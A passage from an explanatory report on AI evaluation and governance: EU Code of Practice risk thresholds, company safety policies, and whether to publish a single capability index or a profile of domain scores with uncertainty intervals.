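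Providers must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that they must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) notes that providers' decisions to develop or release a model depend on whether the risks are acceptable.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a provider can skip this if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. A similar general capability score would be weak evidence of comparable safety.

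Company policies also set thresholds by domain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The thresholds it describes concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The companies commit to testing whether their models are approaching these thresholds. They revise their policies often, so evaluators should check the current version before relying on a threshold.

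Using a general measure to select models for testing can miss specialized models. A small model trained on biological data could fall far below the EU's computation threshold and might not count as a general-purpose model. Regulators would need a separate rule, based on the training data or the intended use, to make sure someone tests it.

### Publishing an index with a profile

A profile of many domain scores also has drawbacks. If each domain needs 40 tasks and each task needs 10 runs, a profile of 20 domains takes 8,000 runs per model. More comparisons also produce more false exceptions. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 64%. Developers can then advertise whichever domain score makes their model look best.

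A single index is easier to read than a profile of separate benchmark scores, and it lets readers compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Readers who see only a profile will probably average it themselves, using unchecked weights. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of the differences between models, but that it misses enough to justify also reporting each benchmark separately.

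The index's maintainer should publish its weights, because they can decide which model comes first. When Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the leader changed in 38% of them. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics. The maintainer could also report how often the leader changes under other reasonable weights.

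Showing the domain scores is more useful than adding a second summary number. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes publishing a measure, Harmony, beside accuracy to show how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. In the paper's example, a model scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology. If the two subdomains are the same size, the formula gives this model the maximum Harmony of 1 despite the 40-point gap, because both scores are equally far from the average.

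Every published score also needs an uncertainty interval. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models.

A useful report could therefore include an overall index, a few domain scores that meet Haberman's criterion, and separate results for every hazardous domain, whether or not those results meet it. The table shows the overall and hazard results for two invented models, P and R, which both solved 60% of 1,000 tasks. The ranges for the hazardous tasks use one-sided 95% limits, calculated on the assumption that the ten tasks are a random sample of their kind.

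| Result | Model P | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 60% (57% to 63%) | 60% (57% to 63%) |
| Hazardous tasks solved | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Likely success rate on similar hazardous tasks | At least 74% | At most 26% |
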